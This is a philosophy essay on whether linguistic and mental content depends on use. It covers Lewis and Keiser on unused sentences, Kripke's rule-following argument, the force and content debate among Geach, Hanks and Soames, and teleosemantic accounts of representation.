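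Unused sentences pose a problem when they are too long or too tangled for people to follow. Short sentences that are never used don't pose this problem. Staudacher notes that if people have a stable disposition to understand a sentence in one way, this can distinguish between languages that give it different meanings, even if nobody ever utters it.

### Comparing very small probabilities

Lewis first tried to solve the problem by making trust more demanding. He proposed to measure how far a listener trusts in L, with respect to a sentence S, by the ratio

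P(S is uttered | S is true in L) / P(S is uttered | S is false in L).

The probabilities are the listener's own degrees of belief. If the ratio is above 1, hearing S would be evidence that S is true in L. For "It's snowing", the figures might be (all the numbers here are invented)

0.02 / 0.0001 = 200.

The ratio can also be high for a sentence that the listener is nearly certain never to hear. A thirty-word remark about a neighbour's accordion might have

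(3 × 10^−20) / (1 × 10^−21) = 30.

If a rival language assigned this remark the condition that pigs fly, its ratio in that language would be about 1, because whether pigs fly has no bearing on whether anyone would make the remark. Lewis hoped that such differences would distinguish L1 from L2 for sentences of any length.

John Hawthorne objected that for some sentences the probability of utterance is exactly zero, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Lewis disagreed. He thought people were less likely to utter a given million-word sentence than a given thousand-word one, and less likely still to utter longer ones. The probabilities couldn't keep falling if they had already reached zero. People might pay nothing for a bet that someone will utter the sentence, but perhaps only because the bet is worth less than the smallest coin. Even if the laws of nature rule out the utterance, nobody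 can be certain what those laws are.

But by 1992 Lewis had his own reason for giving up the repair. Imagine hearing someone embark on an enormous sentence, full of clauses within clauses and phrases like "the aforementioned". You would suspect a bet, a filibuster or an attempt at a record, and would hardly suppose that the speaker was successfully telling you something true. Whether the sentence was true would make almost no difference to the chance of hearing it:

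(1.001 × 10^−1,000,000) / (1.000 × 10^−1,000,000) = 1.001.

Contrary to Hawthorne's objection, the ratio is defined, but it is too close to 1 to count as trust. Counting only serious conversations would exclude the filibuster but not the sincere speaker who loses track of the clauses.

### Straight and bent grammars

Lewis then adopted what he called the obvious solution, extrapolation. Use gives meanings to the sentences people use, and those meanings determine rules of grammar, which give meanings to all the other sentences. For example, anyone who knows what "and" does in "Snow is white and grass is green" has the rule needed to interpret a trillion-word sentence about snow whose clauses are joined by "and".

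Extrapolating from the sentences people have used is difficult because many sets of rules fit them. Lewis's example is a grammar that matches ordinary English except for an extra rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. Presumably no one had ever used such an expression, so nothing anyone had said counted against the extra rule. Lewis calls this grammar "bent", and calls the grammars that linguists would actually propose "straight". On his view, to extrapolate is to continue by straight rules. He admits that the straight grammars that fit the used sentences might disagree about the rest, but he thinks it reasonable to hope that they agree, because the used part of English is large and varied.

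Extrapolation also helps with some short sentences. Speaks reports an example from a later paper by Hawthorne, "The number of trees in Canada is odd". Nobody could have good evidence for this, so hearing it would not make a listener more confident that the number is odd, yet everyone understands it. For sentences whose truth nobody can check, Lewis ignores any pattern in how people use them and takes their meaning from the rules. The sentence about trees then gets its meaning from the use of "number", "trees" and "odd" in other sentences.

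### Addition and quaddition

Lewis says he had avoided this solution because of an argument that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and published in 1982. As Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the argument begins with someone who has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because in the past the person used "+" for quaddition:

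x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57,
x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. The sceptic asks what makes it true that the person was following the rule for addition all along, as we would naturally say. Kripke says, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that his past self had only "a finite number of examples" of the function. The cabbage grammar raises the same problem, because it also matches everything people have done so far but departs from the ordinary rule in a new case.

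The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two demands in the challenge. Some fact must make it true that the person meant addition, and the same fact must show why they ought to answer 125. The sceptic grants the person perfect memory and perfect arithmetic, and isn't asking how anyone can know what they meant. If no fact meets both demands, nobody has ever meant anything definite by "+", or by "green", which people have also applied to only a limited number of things.

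Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact and offers a different account of talk about meaning. On this account, people may still say that Mia means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with theirs in enough cases, but no fact about Mia or her community settles in advance which objects her word is true of.

The argument therefore gives no special reason to doubt the meaning of unused sentences, since it also applies to "68 + 57 = 125", which is short and easy to say. Anyone who uses quaddition to show that a trillion-word sentence has no meaning must also explain why the argument doesn't show the same of "plus".

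Lewis thinks the challenge defeats only accounts of extrapolation that overlook bent rules. If some rules are straight and others bent, there is a right way to continue from finitely many examples. But he cannot define straight rules as short and simple to state in English, because he needs straight rules to explain why English expressions mean what they do. He therefore accepts that he must treat the difference between straight and bent as more basic than language, and perhaps more basic than thought.

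The usual response is to suppose that some properties are more natural than others. Green is more natural than grue, Nelson Goodman's invented property, which in one version belongs to the green things people have come across and the blue things they haven't. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that everyone needs some distinction like this, whatever they think about language. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Without some reason to prefer green, people would have as much evidence that the next emerald will be blue as that it will be green, and could never learn from experience about things they haven't seen.

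The natural properties required for this purpose need not be fundamental in physics. Weatherson points out that colours play no central part in the laws of nature, but people readily make predictions about them. On his reading of Lewis, natural properties affect language only indirectly. They affect which beliefs are reasonable, and a good interpretation attributes reasonable beliefs to people where possible. People's beliefs and expectations then determine what language they speak.

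This makes the view considerably easier to accept, since anyone who trusts induction already accepts most of what it assumes. It meets the sceptic's demand for a fact about what "+" means better than the demand for a fact that would justify answering 125. The naturalness of addition may explain why "+" stands for addition and not quaddition. But it isn't someone's reason for answering 125 if they have never considered which functions are natural.

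Staudacher reports two further doubts that Schiffer raised. First, people's brains might follow a bent grammar, in which case straight extrapolation would give meanings that don't match the way those people process language. Lewis replied that the straight meanings would still be right, because otherwise every linguist who extrapolated would be making risky guesses about the brain. Second, Schiffer imagined people who understand another language only by looking up each sentence in a huge but finite translation manual. They couldn't understand sentences outside the manual, so it seems wrong to say that those sentences have meaning for them.

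Schiffer proposes that unused sentences get their meanings from whatever mechanism speakers have for translating sentences into a language of thought. Staudacher prefers this to Lewis's answer. Schiffer's proposal gives the intuitive result for the people with the manual, but it requires a language of thought, which many philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt exists. It also still needs convention, because a mechanism in one person's head doesn't explain why that person's words mean the same to others.

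### Keiser's dilemma

Keiser (2021) argues in *On Meaning Without Use* that the same problem faces any theory that bases meaning on what people do and think, not just theories based on truthfulness and trust. Any such theory must set conditions for using a language. If unused sentences meet those conditions automatically, the theory overgenerates, because English speakers then count as speaking L2 as well as L1, and also a language in which "12@#:FHp98+" means something. If unused sentences must instead pass a test, such as having a likelihood ratio above 1, many of them fail. The theory then undergenerates, because English speakers no longer count as speaking English.

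Keiser states the resulting argument against theories based on convention roughly as follows:

1. Some populations speak languages that contain unused sentences.
2. Such theories can't distinguish a population's language from one that differs only in its unused sentences.
3. So meaning does not rest on convention.

A sentence counts as used here if people have the right expectations about it, even if nobody ever says it. The unused sentences are therefore only those that nobody can say and interpret.

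Keiser thinks the argument fails on every plausible view of what a grammar is. If a grammar is the simplest set of rules that fits the used sentences, as Lewis held, then use determines the rules, and the rules determine the meanings of the unused sentences, so premise 2 is false. Wayne Davis holds that the rules are conventions about words and ways of combining them. If so, convention indirectly determines the meanings of the unused sentences, and premise 2 is still false.

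The grammar might instead be an inborn or otherwise non-conventional mechanism in speakers' heads, as Noam Chomsky believes. Keiser replies that the used sentences are then all those that speakers have the capacity to produce and understand. If that capacity is infinite, there are no unused sentences. If it is finite, an accurate grammar would generate nothing beyond it, so premise 1 is false. Such a grammar would need an ugly extra rule limiting sentence length. Keiser says that a theorist who leaves this rule out for elegance is merely extrapolating, as Lewis did.

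Keiser's case for rejecting premise 1 relies on an example that Hawthorne used against Lewis. Two people speak languages A and B, which differ only in sentences too long for either of them to utter. They never misunderstand each other. Hawthorne thought this showed that convention alone can't determine which language people speak. Keiser replies that they share a language, the overlap A ∩ B, and that nothing about their communication gives us reason to attribute a larger one to them. Brian Loar had similarly denied that "sentences" nobody can understand belong to our language. Jonathan Bennett preferred to keep them, because a theory without a cut-off is simpler.

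Keiser's argument is strong if a shared language is whatever explains successful communication. But, as she acknowledges, many philosophers also expect a theory of meaning to fit people's judgements about truth and about what follows from what. For example, nobody could finish reading the trillion-word sentence about snow, but anyone who is told how it is built can see that it is true if snow is white. It would be odd to say that a sentence people can understand in this way has no meaning. The case for meaning is weaker for sentences with a thousand nested clauses, because nobody could work out when they would be true without following the rules step by step.

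### Three kinds of unused predicate

Lewis's languages assign truth conditions to whole sentences, so getting extensions for predicates takes another step. Suppose one grammar assigns Kyiv to "Kyiv", Mount Everest to "Mount Everest", and the set of cities to "is a city". A second grammar assigns Mount Everest to "Kyiv" and Kyiv to "Mount Everest", and it replaces Kyiv with Mount Everest in the extension of "is a city". "Kyiv is a city" is still true, and "Mount Everest is a city" is still false. If the second grammar makes the same swap for every other name and predicate, the two grammars give every sentence the same truth condition.

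Lewis accepted this sort of consequence in 1975, saying he knew of no promising way to make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language (quoted in Faculty of Language, a linguistics blog, 2012). According to *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, this theory does not even require a grammar to assign London to "London". So if truthfulness and trust in whole sentences were all that fixed meaning, even "is a city" would have no definite extension, although people use it every day.

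One way to do better is to give words conventions of their own, as Davis does. The other is to appeal again to natural properties, since being a city is more natural than being either Mount Everest or a city other than Kyiv. Weatherson thinks that, as a rule of thumb, a predicate stands for the most natural property that fits the things speakers apply it to. He doesn't regard this as a complete theory, but as a guide for people studying a particular word, who can take the meanings of most other words for granted.

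Suppose one of these solutions works for familiar predicates. Predicates that nobody has ever applied to anything then fall into three kinds.

- **A new compound of familiar words.** "Is a left-handed beekeeper with a purple canoe" is an example, if nobody has said it before.
- **A word that someone has defined but not applied.** Suppose a mathematician writes, "A number is *torvic* if it is prime and its digits add up to 10", and then goes to lunch.
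- **A string that nobody has given a meaning.** Keiser's "12@#:FHp98+" would be one if somebody wrote "is" in front of it.

The theories disagree about which of these have extensions:

| Theory | New compound, short enough to follow | New compound, too long to follow | Defined but never applied | String without a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content requires applying the very expression | No | No | No | No |
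| Conventions of truthfulness and trust alone | Yes | Not settled | Yes, if others accept the definition | Not settled |
| Lewis, with extrapolation by straight rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others accept the definition | No |
| Keiser, with the language limited to what people can use | Yes | No | Yes, if others could use the word | No |

The compound predicate about beekeepers gets its extension from its parts. It is true of a person if and only if that person is left-handed, keeps bees and has a purple canoe. If there are no such people, the predicate still has an extension, the empty set. Whether anyone satisfies the predicate depends on beekeepers, not on whether anyone talks about them.

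"Torvic" is true of 19, 37 and 73. It isn't true of 28, which isn't prime, or of 23, whose digits add up to 5. The mathematician hasn't called any of these numbers torvic, but the definition uses "prime", "digits" and "add up", which have established uses. The new word doesn't need its own pattern of use if it is connected with words that have one.

If the mathematician publishes the definition, readers who accept it will know what they may truthfully say with "torvic". A definition in a locked notebook is a harder case for a theory of public language. Staudacher holds that no single person can give a word a meaning in a public language. The definition may still fix the word's extension in the mathematician's private vocabulary, and anyone who finds and understands it could work out that 19 is in that extension.

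Reiland defends an older alternative to conventions, the view that an expression has meaning because a rule governs its use. Speakers can use a word with its meaning even when they deliberately break its rule, as long as the rule is in force for them. This view fits "torvic" well, because a rule can be in force before anyone has followed or broken it, just as the rule for moving a bishop covers chess positions that have never arisen. But the sceptic can still ask what makes the rule in force the ordinary bishop rule rather than a bent rule that differs from it in some unplayed position.

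The meaningless string "is 12@#:FHp98+" has no extension, because it sets no condition that things could meet or fail to meet. "Is a round square" does set a condition, and its extension is empty because nothing is both round and square. Conventions of truthfulness and trust alone don't settle whether the string has a meaning. People never utter it, so their behaviour fits languages in which it has a meaning as well as those in which it has none. Straight rules exclude its having a meaning, since no ordinary rule of English gives it one.

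If someone defined the string tomorrow to mean torvic, it would then be true of 19. The number would have been torvic all along, but the string would not have been true of it before the definition. Philosophers disagree about whether there are unspoken words. David Kaplan denied that there are. Miller, in *There are no uninstantiated words*, defends the slightly weaker view that there may be unspoken words but no uninstantiated ones. On either view, "torvic" is a word, because the mathematician has written it down.

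### Objects nobody has described

People constantly use "is green", but nobody has applied it to most green things, such as an emerald buried so deep that nobody will ever see it. Its extension therefore has to include objects that people have never talked about.

Weatherson compares English with a language that is the same except that "green" means grue. He stipulates that grue differs from green only among objects that neither the speaker nor anyone the speaker talks to could have met. The buried emerald is green but not grue. Suppose a speaker who has seen many emeralds says "All emeralds are green." If the word meant grue, the speaker would be claiming, without evidence, that emeralds nobody could have seen are blue. A listener who believed this because of the remark would be just as unreasonable. It is better not to attribute pointless irrationality to people, so the better interpretation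 is that "green" means green and is therefore true of the buried emerald.

Restricting a language to the sentences people can use doesn't solve the problem. "The emerald under this hill is green" is short and easy to say and understand. Keiser can avoid giving an account of the trillion-word sentence by denying that it belongs to English, but this one clearly does. If it has a truth value, something must make "green" stand for green and not grue, and past examples are too few to do that alone. Even those who reject infinitely long lists of sentences therefore need natural properties, or something else that selects green over grue.

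Appealing to natural properties doesn't settle every case. It favours green over grue, but it may not favour either looking green or having green pigment over the other, since people make reliable predictions about both. If Pia's painted leaves are a doubtful case for the reason Travis gives, then so is a painted leaf that nobody has ever seen.

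## Whether content requires assertion

Nobody asserts a sentence that nobody uses, but people can also use a sentence without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, the street is wet" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. An actor who shouts "It is raining!" in a play doesn't claim it either. If content required assertion, it would be hard to explain how anyone understands these remarks.

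### Force and Geach's argument

The distinction between force and content goes back to Frege. A statement and a question can differ in force but share a content, which Frege called a thought and philosophers now usually call a proposition. Frege also believed that a content could be true without anyone thinking it. "That someone thinks it has nothing to do with the truth of a thought," he wrote, in a passage that Odland (2024) quotes in *Truth in the World*.

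In *Assertion*, Peter Geach defended the distinction by looking at inference. As Stokke (2016) reports in *Propositional Content*, a review of a book by Peter Hanks, Geach observed that a proposition can occur "now asserted, now unasserted" and still be the same proposition. Take the inference "If it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; so the street is wet." The argument runs:

1. The inference is valid.
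2. It is valid only if "it is raining" has the same content in both premises.
3. Someone who gives the argument asserts that it is raining in the second premise but not in the first.
4. So "it is raining" can have the same content whether or not the speaker is asserting it.
5. So assertive force is no part of that content.

Premise 2 is there because a change of content would make the inference invalid. Suppose someone argues, "If Tom is at the bank, his feet are wet. Tom is at the bank. So his feet are wet." If "bank" means a riverbank in the first sentence and a place to deposit cheques in the second, the first two sentences could both be true while Tom's feet are dry. Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since people can say "If it is raining, the street is wet" during a drought.

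García-Carpintero goes further in *Pretense, Cancellation, and the Act Theory of Propositions*, concluding that "it is raining" occurs in the conditional with no force at all, not even the neutral one of entertaining an idea. The argument is that whether the street is wet depends on whether it is raining, not on whether anybody asserts or even considers that it is. That may not follow, because a speaker can perform an act without talking about it. But the weaker conclusion in step 4 is enough to show that a sentence can have its content on an occasion when nobody asserts it.

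### Propositions as types of act

Hanks resists step 5 because of a different problem. A belief is true or false because the proposition believed is, but it is less clear what makes a proposition true or false. Beliefs and sentences can't explain this if they get their own truth conditions from propositions. On the traditional view, propositions simply have truth conditions, independently of minds and languages. Hanks and Scott Soames find this mysterious, and both reverse the explanation. On their view, people represent things as being one way or another, and a proposition is a type of act or event in which they do so. A type is something like the waltz, and each particular dance is an instance of it.

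According to Hanks, someone who judges or asserts that Clinton is eloquent refers to Clinton, expresses the property of eloquence, and predicates that property of her. As Stokke explains, Hanks writes the type of act as

├ ⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩.

The symbol ├ stands for predicating, which for Hanks is assertive by nature. The type ├⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩ is true if and only if Clinton is eloquent, because that is when its instances are true. Asking whether she is eloquent is an act of another type, ?⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩, and telling her to be eloquent is an act of type !⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩. García-Carpintero mentions Peter Pagin's observation that these formulas visibly share a part, which looks much like Frege's content without force. On Hanks's view, however, the shared part is neither true nor false until somebody predicates the property of Clinton.

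Soames (2023), in *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, takes predication to be neutral. On his view, the proposition that a mug is red is the type of event in which somebody predicates redness of the mug, whether by seeing, imagining or judging it to be red. Judging that the mug is red involves both representing it as red and endorsing that representation, while asserting it involves a public commitment. Imagining the mug as red requires neither endorsement nor public commitment.

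The philosopher Jeff Speaks objected that he never notices a separate event of predicating when he sees or judges something. Soames (2023) replies in *Clarifying and Improving the Cognitive Theory to Meet its Explanatory Burden* that there is nothing separate to notice. Every punch at a bag is a punch with the right hand or with the left. Similarly, every event of predicating redness is an event of seeing something as red, imagining it as red, or representing it as red in some other way.

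Calling an act true or false may also seem a category mistake. *Cognitive Propositions* (2023) compares truth with intelligence. People call an act intelligent when those who perform it behave intelligently. Similarly, an act of representing something is true if performing it means representing the thing as it is.

Hanks (2014) raises a more serious objection to Soames in a review of *New Thinking about Propositions*, where he calls neutral predication incoherent. If I predicate redness of a blue mug, I have represented it inaccurately, and so, Hanks says, I have made a mistake. But if my predication was neutral, I took no stand on the mug's colour, so there was nothing for me to be mistaken about.

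An example that Soames uses for another purpose suggests an answer to Hanks's objection. A white poster looks red under a coloured light. The visual experience represents the poster as red, so it is inaccurate whether or not the viewer believes it. A viewer who knows about the light makes no mistake. Hanks could reply that the experience involves a commitment to the poster's being red, even if the viewer makes no such commitment. That is harder to say about someone who idly imagines the Eiffel Tower painted green. The imagining doesn't match the tower, but the person isn't wrong about anything. So it seems that a representation can be inaccurate without anything being in error, and Hanks's objection depends on this being impossible.

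### Cancelling the force

Hanks needs to explain how a speaker can predicate something assertively in an "if" clause without asserting it. His answer is that some contexts cancel the force. Someone who says "If it is raining, the street is wet" does describe the weather as rainy, just as in asserting that it is raining. But the word "if" creates a context in which this act doesn't have its usual consequences. The speaker needn't have any evidence of rain, and hasn't said anything false if the sun is out. Adapting Hanks's notation, the two premises of Geach's inference contain

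~├ ⟨the weather, RAINY⟩ and ├ ⟨the weather, RAINY⟩.

The sign ~ marks the context, not a further act, so both premises contain an act of the same type, ├ ⟨the weather, RAINY⟩. The inference therefore doesn't depend on a shift in meaning.

Hanks can thus accept steps 1 to 4 and reject only step 5. He holds that force belongs to the content even where the context cancels it. But he thereby concedes that a particular occurrence of "it is raining" can have its content when nobody asserts it, so his dispute with Frege is about what content is made of.

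García-Carpintero sets out a dilemma that several philosophers, including Indrek Reiland, have presented to Hanks. If cancellation removes the assertive force, what remains still has a truth condition, so the truth condition didn't depend on the force. If what remains is an act of predicating without commitment, it is hard to distinguish from Soames's neutral predication. Hanks replies that cancellation removes nothing from the act. He compares predicating to a tackle in American football. Tackling an opponent who is holding the ball in his own end zone scores a safety, worth two points, during a game, but exactly the same tackle scores nothing during practice.

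García-Carpintero doubts the comparison. The bare tackle corresponds to making sounds, and someone who makes the same sounds as an elocution exercise needn't be representing anything. Hanks has to explain how an act can still represent the weather as rainy when it no longer commits the speaker to rain. The tackle doesn't show how this is possible, because it isn't about anything.

Stokke finds a similar difficulty in the notation. If Hanks marks the actor's context with ~, he could just as well mark the ordinary speaker's context with +. Both contexts would then share the proposition ├ ⟨Clinton, ELOQUENT⟩, which would become an assertion only in an assertive context. That is very close to Geach's view. Hanks appeals to Michael Dummett's point that an actor can't turn a line in a play into a real assertion merely by believing and meaning it. Stokke replies that Dummett's point may show that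 the theatre matters without showing that the actor's act has something extra.

Jinho Kang argued that if predication can't be both neutral and true or false for Soames, it can't be for Hanks in "if" clauses either. *Cancelled Predication and Target-Shifting* (2019) agrees that Hanks faces this problem and finds Hanks's own answers unconvincing, but maintains that other parts of his theory could solve it. The objection seems right as it stands. When the context cancels the commitment, the speaker takes no stand on whether it is raining, yet "it is raining" must still be true or false for the inference to work.

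Hanks's best defence is that Frege needs cancellation too. In the lecture *Varieties of cancellation*, Hanks points out that Frege associated declarative form with assertion. "It is raining" has that form in the conditional, so Frege also needs something to stop the speaker from asserting it there. A theory of language may therefore need cancellation, but it doesn't follow that force is part of the content. Frege could say that "if" suspends a convention about how people use declarative sentences without changing their content. Hanks recognises this alternative but rejects it because he thinks only what takes a stand can be true or false, which brings the dispute back to the Eiffel Tower example.

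He also denies that cancellation needs a general theory, since jokes, plays and conditionals cancel force in different ways. *Force Cancellation and Force Liberation* objects that the number of cancelling contexts then seems to grow without limit. Someone who says "It is probably raining" or "It is more likely to rain than to snow" doesn't assert that it is raining, so each sentence would need its own cancelling context. The paper proposes instead that speakers can perform these acts with a variety of forces, such as conditional assertion.

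### Recanati on simulated assertion

François Recanati tries to supply the general account that Hanks thinks unnecessary. In one of Recanati's examples, which García-Carpintero reports, Bert tells Alex, "You are an idiot!", and Alex replies, "I am an idiot. Very nice of you." Alex isn't admitting to being an idiot. Recanati distinguishes the force that a sentence's grammatical form indicates from the commitment its speaker takes on. Alex simulates an assertion by echoing Bert's, and so uses an assertive sentence without taking on the commitment.

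Recanati thinks cancellation in general works by simulation. A speaker who says "If it is raining, the street is wet" simulates the assertion that it is raining to say what else would then be true. This proposal explains why the same words appear in both premises of a modus ponens argument, and it keeps the idea that asserting is basic and merely considering something is derived from it.

It also deals with fiction better than Hanks's account does. Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves* includes a passage about two men who released dolphins from the University of Hawaii in 1977 and faced grand theft charges. García-Carpintero, following the philosopher Kathleen Stock, thinks that Fowler is asserting this as well as telling a story, and that readers could fairly complain if it were false. If fiction cancelled assertion, she couldn't do both. But simulating something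 is compatible with really doing it, as when an actor plays a man drinking whisky by drinking whisky.

García-Carpintero accepts that people simulate assertions in mockery and in novels with a narrator. But he sees no evidence that they do so whenever they use a sentence without asserting it. A philosopher who introduces a thought experiment can simply ask readers to imagine a case, without pretending to be someone who reports it as fact. People who use "if" don't seem to be impersonating anyone either. Simulation also depends partly on what the speaker intends, and intentions have content. An account that uses simulation to explain how all unasserted contents are possible must therefore explain the content of that intention too.

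Recanati has also examined the view, which Geach associated with Spinoza, that a thought is assertive unless it occurs only as part of a more complicated thought. In Collège de France's *La distinction force/contenu* (2021), the programme of a conference Recanati organised, Eric Mandelbaum argues that people automatically believe the propositions they encounter, and can try to reject them only afterwards. This psychological claim might support the view, but even if it is right, it concerns the order in which attitudes arise. Someone who hears that bats are blind, believes it for half a second and then rejects it still has the same proposition in mind after the belief has gone.

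### Whether somebody must assert something

Perhaps "it is raining" can occur unasserted in a conditional only because people assert it, or other sentences with the same words, at other times. García-Carpintero distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Content depends *specifically* on assertion if each proposition requires a particular assertive act. It depends *generically* on assertion if there could be no propositions without some acts of that sort. Geach's argument counts heavily against the specific kind but not against the generic kind, because the person who gives the inference asserts many things.

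García-Carpintero defends generic dependence. On this view, a sentence gets its meaning from its words, and the words get theirs from contributing to sentences that people use to perform acts such as assertion. "It is raining" can then have a content in an "if" clause, or in a sentence nobody has ever uttered, as long as people use sentences containing its words to perform such acts elsewhere.

The use that gives a predicate its content may not have to be assertion. Suppose a building crew uses language only for giving orders. When the foreman calls "Bring a green tile", the others fetch one, and if somebody brings a blue tile, the foreman sends it back. This practice seems to give "green" an extension, since some tiles satisfy the order and others don't, although nobody has ever said that a tile is green. The workers presumably need beliefs about the colours of tiles, but believing isn't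 asserting. So content in a public language may depend on an established practice that doesn't include assertion.

### Truths nobody has stated

There are presumably truths about distant parts of the Milky Way that nobody will ever state or think. This looks like a problem for the view that propositions are types of act, since nobody ever performs those acts.

Hanks holds that types exist whether or not they have instances, so the proposition that Clinton is eloquent would exist even if nobody had ever called her eloquent. Soames requires a little more, namely that people have performed the acts that make up the proposition, even if they have never put them together. On his account, the proposition that Neptune is ticklish exists because somebody has thought about Neptune and somebody has called something ticklish. In his reply to Speaks, Soames relaxes this requirement to cover numbers that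 nobody has thought of but that anyone who has mastered the numerals could name.

Most individual molecules don't meet even the relaxed condition. Soames accepts that the proposition that a certain molecule is a molecule may not exist, but says it can still be true, just as Socrates can be admired without existing. Odland argues that this can't work because there is nothing that doesn't exist.

Odland's own solution starts from particular representations, such as one person's belief or utterance, and treats these as what is fundamentally true or false. Kinds of representation are true in a derivative sense:

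A kind of representation is true if and only if, were it to have instances, they would be true.

Odland's example is the claim that the Milky Way is a galaxy, joined to itself by "and" twenty thousand times. Presumably nobody will ever make this claim. But if somebody did, and nothing else were relevantly different, the Milky Way would still be a galaxy, so the claim would be true. Odland compares this with calling a model of car red. The model has no surface to reflect light, but we call it red because of what the individual cars are like.

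The definition has an odd consequence. Suppose that a pebble on the seabed weighs 31 grams, and that nobody ever says or thinks so. Now consider the claim

The pebble weighs 31 grams, and nobody ever says or thinks that it does.

This seems to describe the situation correctly. But anyone who made the claim would thereby say that the pebble weighs 31 grams, which would make the second half false. Its instances would therefore be false, so the claim isn't true by Odland's definition. Yet if someone could make the second claim without making the first, each half is separately true by the definition, and joining two true claims with "and" would produce an untrue one.

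Odland accepts this, arguing that a true claim ought to be one that somebody could truly make. To soften the result, Odland distinguishes being true *at* a situation from being true *in* it. The claim that there are no representations is true at a universe without any, because it describes that universe correctly, but it would not be true in that universe, because making it there would falsify it. Likewise, the claim about the pebble is true at the actual world without being true. As for "and", Odland thinks logic is about particular representations, and whenever someone makes a claim of the form "A and B", it is true if and only if both parts are.

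This is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because the claim correctly describes both the pebble and everyone's silence. If a claim is true whenever things are as its content represents them, this one is true, and the problem comes from requiring that somebody be able to express it without changing the facts. Odland notes that a definition could instead derive the truth of a conjunction from the truth of its parts. That would give the ordinary answer here, that the claim is true, although other claims that describe themselves as unstated might still cause trouble.

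Even if Odland's definition is right, it makes content depend very little on use. It concerns what would be true if somebody made the claim, whether or not anybody does. When the claim is simply that the pebble weighs 31 grams, what would be true depends on the pebble. The possible speakers matter only because they have to be making that claim and not another, and we can't pick them out without already knowing what the claim represents. *The redundancy of the act* makes a similar objection to act theories in general, arguing that act types explain why particular acts have the contents they do, and not the other way round.

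Caplan, Tillman and colleagues (2013) raise a related problem in *Not the optimistic type* for Hanks's claim that types inherit their truth conditions from their instances. Types don't inherit everything their instances have in common. Every instance of a type is an instance of that type, but the type is not an instance of itself. Nor does every type whose instances represent something seem to be a proposition. Every act of eating a cookie while thinking of Mother Teresa as praying represents her as praying, but eating the cookie doesn't belong in any proposition. Act theorists can restrict which properties are inherited and by which types, but then they need to justify those restrictions.

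Soames's theory still ties propositions to actual use, because a proposition exists only if people have performed, or could systematically arrive at, the acts that make it up. But he allows propositions to be true without existing, so the proposition about the molecule can be true even if no one ever thinks of it.

### Thoughts without commitment

People also represent things to themselves without asserting or believing them. To prove that √2 is irrational, a mathematician supposes that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Writing a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, and a and b have a common factor after all. The proof shows that the supposition is false, so the supposition must have a truth condition. But the mathematician never believed it, and may have begun the proof to refute it.

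Fear can work the same way. A visitor on a glass-bottomed bridge may be certain that it is safe and still fear that it will break. The fear will come true if and only if the bridge breaks. People also have beliefs that nobody has put into words, even privately. Soames points out that believing something may require only a disposition to judge it. Most people presumably believe that no circle has 726 sides, although few have considered it.

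Hanks counts judging as an inner form of predication, so he could treat supposing and fearing as further cases of cancellation. Ghalbi (2023), in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, argues that anyone who takes predicating to be committal needs a notion like cancellation to explain non-committal acts of representing, even if they solve Geach's problem another way. But once the theory has to cover suppositions, fears and idle daydreams, it is hard to see what the commitment in predicating contributes to their content.

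Animals, too, may represent things without asserting anything. A rat that has learned where the food is in a maze may still run there after an experimenter has moved it. If the rat has an inner map of the maze, the map is now wrong, but it isn't a speech act. The rat has no audience or conventions, and it hasn't vouched for anything. Soames wants his theory to cover such creatures, which can represent things as being a certain way even if they can't think about propositions.

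When the rat runs to the corner for food, an inner state guides its behaviour. This is downstream use, not assertion, and calling it a "commitment" to the food's being there stretches the word. Biological theories of content begin with effects of this kind.

Geach's argument doesn't show that content can do without use in this broader sense. The speaker uses "it is raining" in both premises, asserting it in one to report the weather and leaving it unasserted in the other to connect the weather with the state of the street. The unasserted attitudes also affect reasoning and action. The supposition about √2 leads to the contradiction, and the fear makes the visitor hold on to the rail.

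## Whether an inner state's content depends on what reads it

The signal that makes a frog shoot out its tongue occurs whenever something small and dark moves past. This is usually an insect, but the frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed by an experimenter. It seems natural to say the frog has then made a mistake, because its signal was about food and there was no food. But no speaker or community gave the signal this content, so the content must have another source.

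The simplest theory looks only at causes:

A state R represents that an F is present if and only if an F causes every occurrence of R.

Like the purely informational notion of representation, this theory leaves no room for error. Since pellets can cause the frog's signal, on this theory the signal means "fly or pellet", and anything else that fools the frog is added to the list. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or". Even without pellets, the theory doesn't settle what the signal is about. A passing fly causes the signal, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern this light makes on the frog's retina. The signal correlates with all of these, and with food, but it presumably isn't about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that finding room for error and determining content are not separate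 tasks, because a signal's content determines which of its occurrences are errors.

Many philosophers have tried to solve both problems by asking what the signal is for. On the usual account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for doing so. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't perform it. Theories that explain content through such functions are called teleosemantic. They allow for error because a mechanism can fail to perform its function. The theories differ on whether content depends mainly on the function of the mechanism that produces the signal or the function of the one that acts on it.

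### What the tongue needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that evolution or learning has fitted to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue. The signal's content is the condition it had to correspond to for earlier consumers to perform their function in what Millikan calls the Normal way. A mechanism works in the Normal way when it works as it did on the occasions that explain why such mechanisms still exist, even if those occasions were rare. Most sperm never reach an egg, for example, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for fertilisation.

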